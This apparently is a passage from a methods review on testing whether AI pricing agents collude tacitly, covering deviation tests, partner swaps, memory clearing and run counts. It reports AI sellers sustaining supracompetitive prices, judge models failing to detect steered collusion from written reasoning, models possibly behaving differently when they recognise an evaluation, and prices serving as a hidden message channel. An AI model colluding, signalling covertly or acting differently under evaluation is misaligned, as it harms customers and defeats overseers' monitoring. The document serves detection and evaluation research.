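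**Forced price changes.** None of these measures shows why prices are high. The basic test for that is still Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut, which must be large enough for rivals to notice.

This test can mislead without controls. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market and then froze their strategies. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. But the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when they forced a seller to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 914 pairs, the programs reached the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance.

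Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen rival. The usual one-round price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but the best plan raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported far smaller losses from not playing the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say those losses come from a single step, while their own figure allows for a sequence of deviations. They also trained their programs for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, which may have left more mistakes uncorrected.

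Their result weakens the case that these programs keep prices high through deterrence. It doesn't rule out punishment, since a rule that punishes every unexpected price, including a higher one, can be part of an equilibrium. But a price drop followed by a recovery isn't enough to show that the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

Evaluators should therefore also force a price rise, run a control with no forced change, and try longer deviations, such as five rounds at the lower price or a permanent undercut. These comparisons are fairly easy with language models, because evaluators can copy a market at round 150, including the sellers' notes, and continue it in several ways. The certification paper used this method to look for turning points, playing ten short continuations from each round of ten recorded runs.

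The best evidence of deterrence would be that rivals react more strongly to a price cut than to a price rise, and that every deviation tested earns less than the control over roughly the next 20 rounds. Evaluators should concentrate on the rivals' replies, because the seller forced to deviate could behave oddly when its notes don't match the price in its history.

**Partner swaps.** In the same study, the programs' price index averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with programs from other runs. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a similar sharp drop. To test language models, evaluators could let a market's prices settle and then replace one seller with a copy from another run that keeps its notes from that run, a new copy without notes, or another developer's model.

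Evaluators should score the first ten rounds after a swap separately, because language models can adapt while the market is running. If prices fall and then recover, the sellers can rebuild coordination with a new rival. If prices don't move, either the sellers share a general strategy or their prices never depended on the rival. A forced price cut after the swap can distinguish these two explanations.

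Evaluators should **clear the sellers' memory** by erasing their notes, their price history, or both. If sellers with no memory return to the same price, a shared habit is enough to explain it. If the price persists when the history is erased but not when the notes are, the notes probably maintain the convention. Lengthening the history beyond Lee's 20 rounds would also help, because sellers could still see what happened after early price cuts.

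**Stated reasons.** A model's written reasoning can suggest what to test next, but it can't replace the tests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compared a DeepSeek model's internal activity before its markets became more collusive with its activity before they became less so. Adding the difference to the model's activity, or subtracting it, could move the profit index from 0.01 to 0.78. Another model read the written reasoning and judged the probability of collusion to be 32 to 34 percent throughout. None of the seven judge models tested tracked the change in behaviour.

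This intervention is artificial, and reasoning may be more informative in an unaltered model. Still, a judge that misses the difference between Nash and near-monopoly profits can't certify a seller as competitive. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion in teams of AI agents, likewise raises the question of whether auditors need to measure what agents do as well as have a model rate their messages. It also points out that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, which is a reason to make the market look like ordinary work.

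To call coordination tacit, evaluators have to rule out communication, including hidden messages. Each model should run in its own session, with no shared files, tools or notes. *How language model agents reshape price competition* recommends recording the model version, prompt, everything the model observes, its memory, its recommended price, how the program samples prices and any human override.

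Even then, prices can carry messages. A price from 0.00 to 5.00 in whole cents has 501 possible values, or about nine bits per round, which is more than enough to encode a letter. Evaluators can round the prices that rivals see to the nearest ten cents, or add slight noise to the last digit. If coordination then disappears, they should search the original prices for a code, though rounding also makes small price cuts harder to see.

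Evaluators can also test a seller against a replay of a rival's old prices, which the seller can't exchange messages with or influence. If the seller still settles on the usual high price, neither communication nor mutual adjustment is needed to explain that price.

### How many runs, and which first

All 200 rounds of a market together provide one observation. When Lee split runs into 50-round stretches, differences between runs accounted for 75 to 99 percent of the variation in the collusion index. When that share is 90 percent, three stretches from one run contain about as much information as 1.07 separate runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that small variations in one agent's output can spread through the later interaction and make runs differ more.

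Suppose that 85 percent of runs coordinate in one condition and 50 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, evaluators need

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.50))² / 0.35² ≈ 27

runs per condition, where 0.675 is the average of the two rates. A more cautious calculation for small samples gives about 33. With 20 runs per condition, as in Lee's experiment, the chance of detecting this difference is about 67 percent, and with Keppo and colleagues' ten it is about 38 percent. A smaller difference, between 70 and 50 percent, needs about 93 runs per condition.

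Combining four seller counts, four model origins, four levels of feedback and two cost structures gives 128 conditions, or 3,456 runs at 27 runs per condition. With 200 rounds per run and 3.5 sellers on average, that is 2.4 million model calls. At the list prices Lee gives for the four cheap models, and assuming prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the calls would cost roughly $1,500. Lee completed 110 four-seller runs in under three hours, so the whole set might take about four days.

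Using a reasoning model that wrote 5,000 tokens per decision at $10 per million would cost about $120,000. Keppo and colleagues' 100 runs took 2,235 hours on their own hardware, and at that rate 3,456 runs would take almost nine years. The 128 conditions leave out the payoff version, patience, wording, price scale and what the sellers know about their rivals. Including these five factors at two levels each would raise the number of conditions to 4,096.

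A sensible order would be:

1. Check that each model can find the best price alone, that pairs with a myopic goal end near Nash, and that no message channel exists.
2. Compare two to five sellers, using copies of one model and models from different developers, with equal costs and visible prices. These eight conditions need 216 runs. They fill the largest gap, because Lee's markets all had four sellers and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' all had two.
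3. Wherever profits are high, force price changes, swap partners and clear memory. These tests start from finished runs and so cost little.
4. Repeat the markets with three, four and five sellers using incentive-constant payoffs, which adds six conditions and 162 runs.
5. Screen the remaining conditions with a fractional design, which tests a balanced selection of the combinations.

Sixteen of the 128 conditions are enough for a first screening. In the table below, each feedback level appears once in every row and once in every column. Costs are equal in two of the four cells in each row, in each column and at each feedback level, and unequal in the other two.

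| Sellers | Same model | Same family | Different developers | Different developers, after joint practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rival data, equal costs | Prices, unequal | Profits, unequal | Both, equal |
| 3 | Prices, equal | No rival data, unequal | Both, unequal | Profits, equal |
| 4 | Profits, unequal | Both, equal | No rival data, equal | Prices, unequal |
| 5 | Both, unequal | Profits, equal | Prices, equal | No rival data, unequal |

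Eight runs per cell would make 128 runs in all, with 32 for each number of sellers, each origin and each feedback level, and 64 for each cost structure. That is enough to detect the larger difference in the example above if it holds on average across the other conditions.

Because the design omits some combinations of conditions, it can't separate a condition's own effect from the joint effect of some others. For example, copies of one model have unequal costs only in larger groups, while models from different developers without joint practice have them only in smaller ones. An apparent effect of unequal costs could therefore arise because group size affects copies differently. If a condition shows a large effect, evaluators should vary it alone in new runs. They should also mix the conditions within each day and spread the runs over several days, since an unannounced model update could otherwise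 look like the effect of a condition.

### What pricing games leave out

Pricing games are convenient because evaluators can calculate the Nash and joint-profit benchmarks, which is rarely possible in real markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* lists some features missing from its markets, including inventory, customers who search for offers, sellers with many products, and prices that change at different times.

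The certification paper responds that simple markets probably understate collusion, because real ones have stable groups of competitors and predictable seasons. But real markets also have new entrants, unequal costs and changing demand, and random entry and exit disrupted Calvano and colleagues' programs. The experiments can show that coordination is possible and what affects it, but they can't predict how much real prices would rise.

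Other tasks differ more fundamentally from pricing. Coordination between sellers harms their customers, whereas in most joint work the problem is a failure to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate kinds of failure. A pricing game tests mainly for collusion, so a low collusion index doesn't show that models would work well together or avoid damaging conflict.

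The effect of mixing models can also depend on the task. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. In a preliminary test, mixed teams scored between the two. But in Lee's pricing market, some mixtures earned more than either model did with its own copies. The two tasks have different incentives, since a seller can gain by undercutting its rivals while a Hanabi player gains nothing by letting a partner down.

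Many tasks for AI agents lie between these two, with partly shared goals and negotiation in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for such settings in which agents are ranked in scenarios they have not seen, and the top five then play with one another. Evaluators could add partner swaps and cleared memory to such a contest, but they would have no Nash benchmark and would need another way to decide how much coordination is too much.
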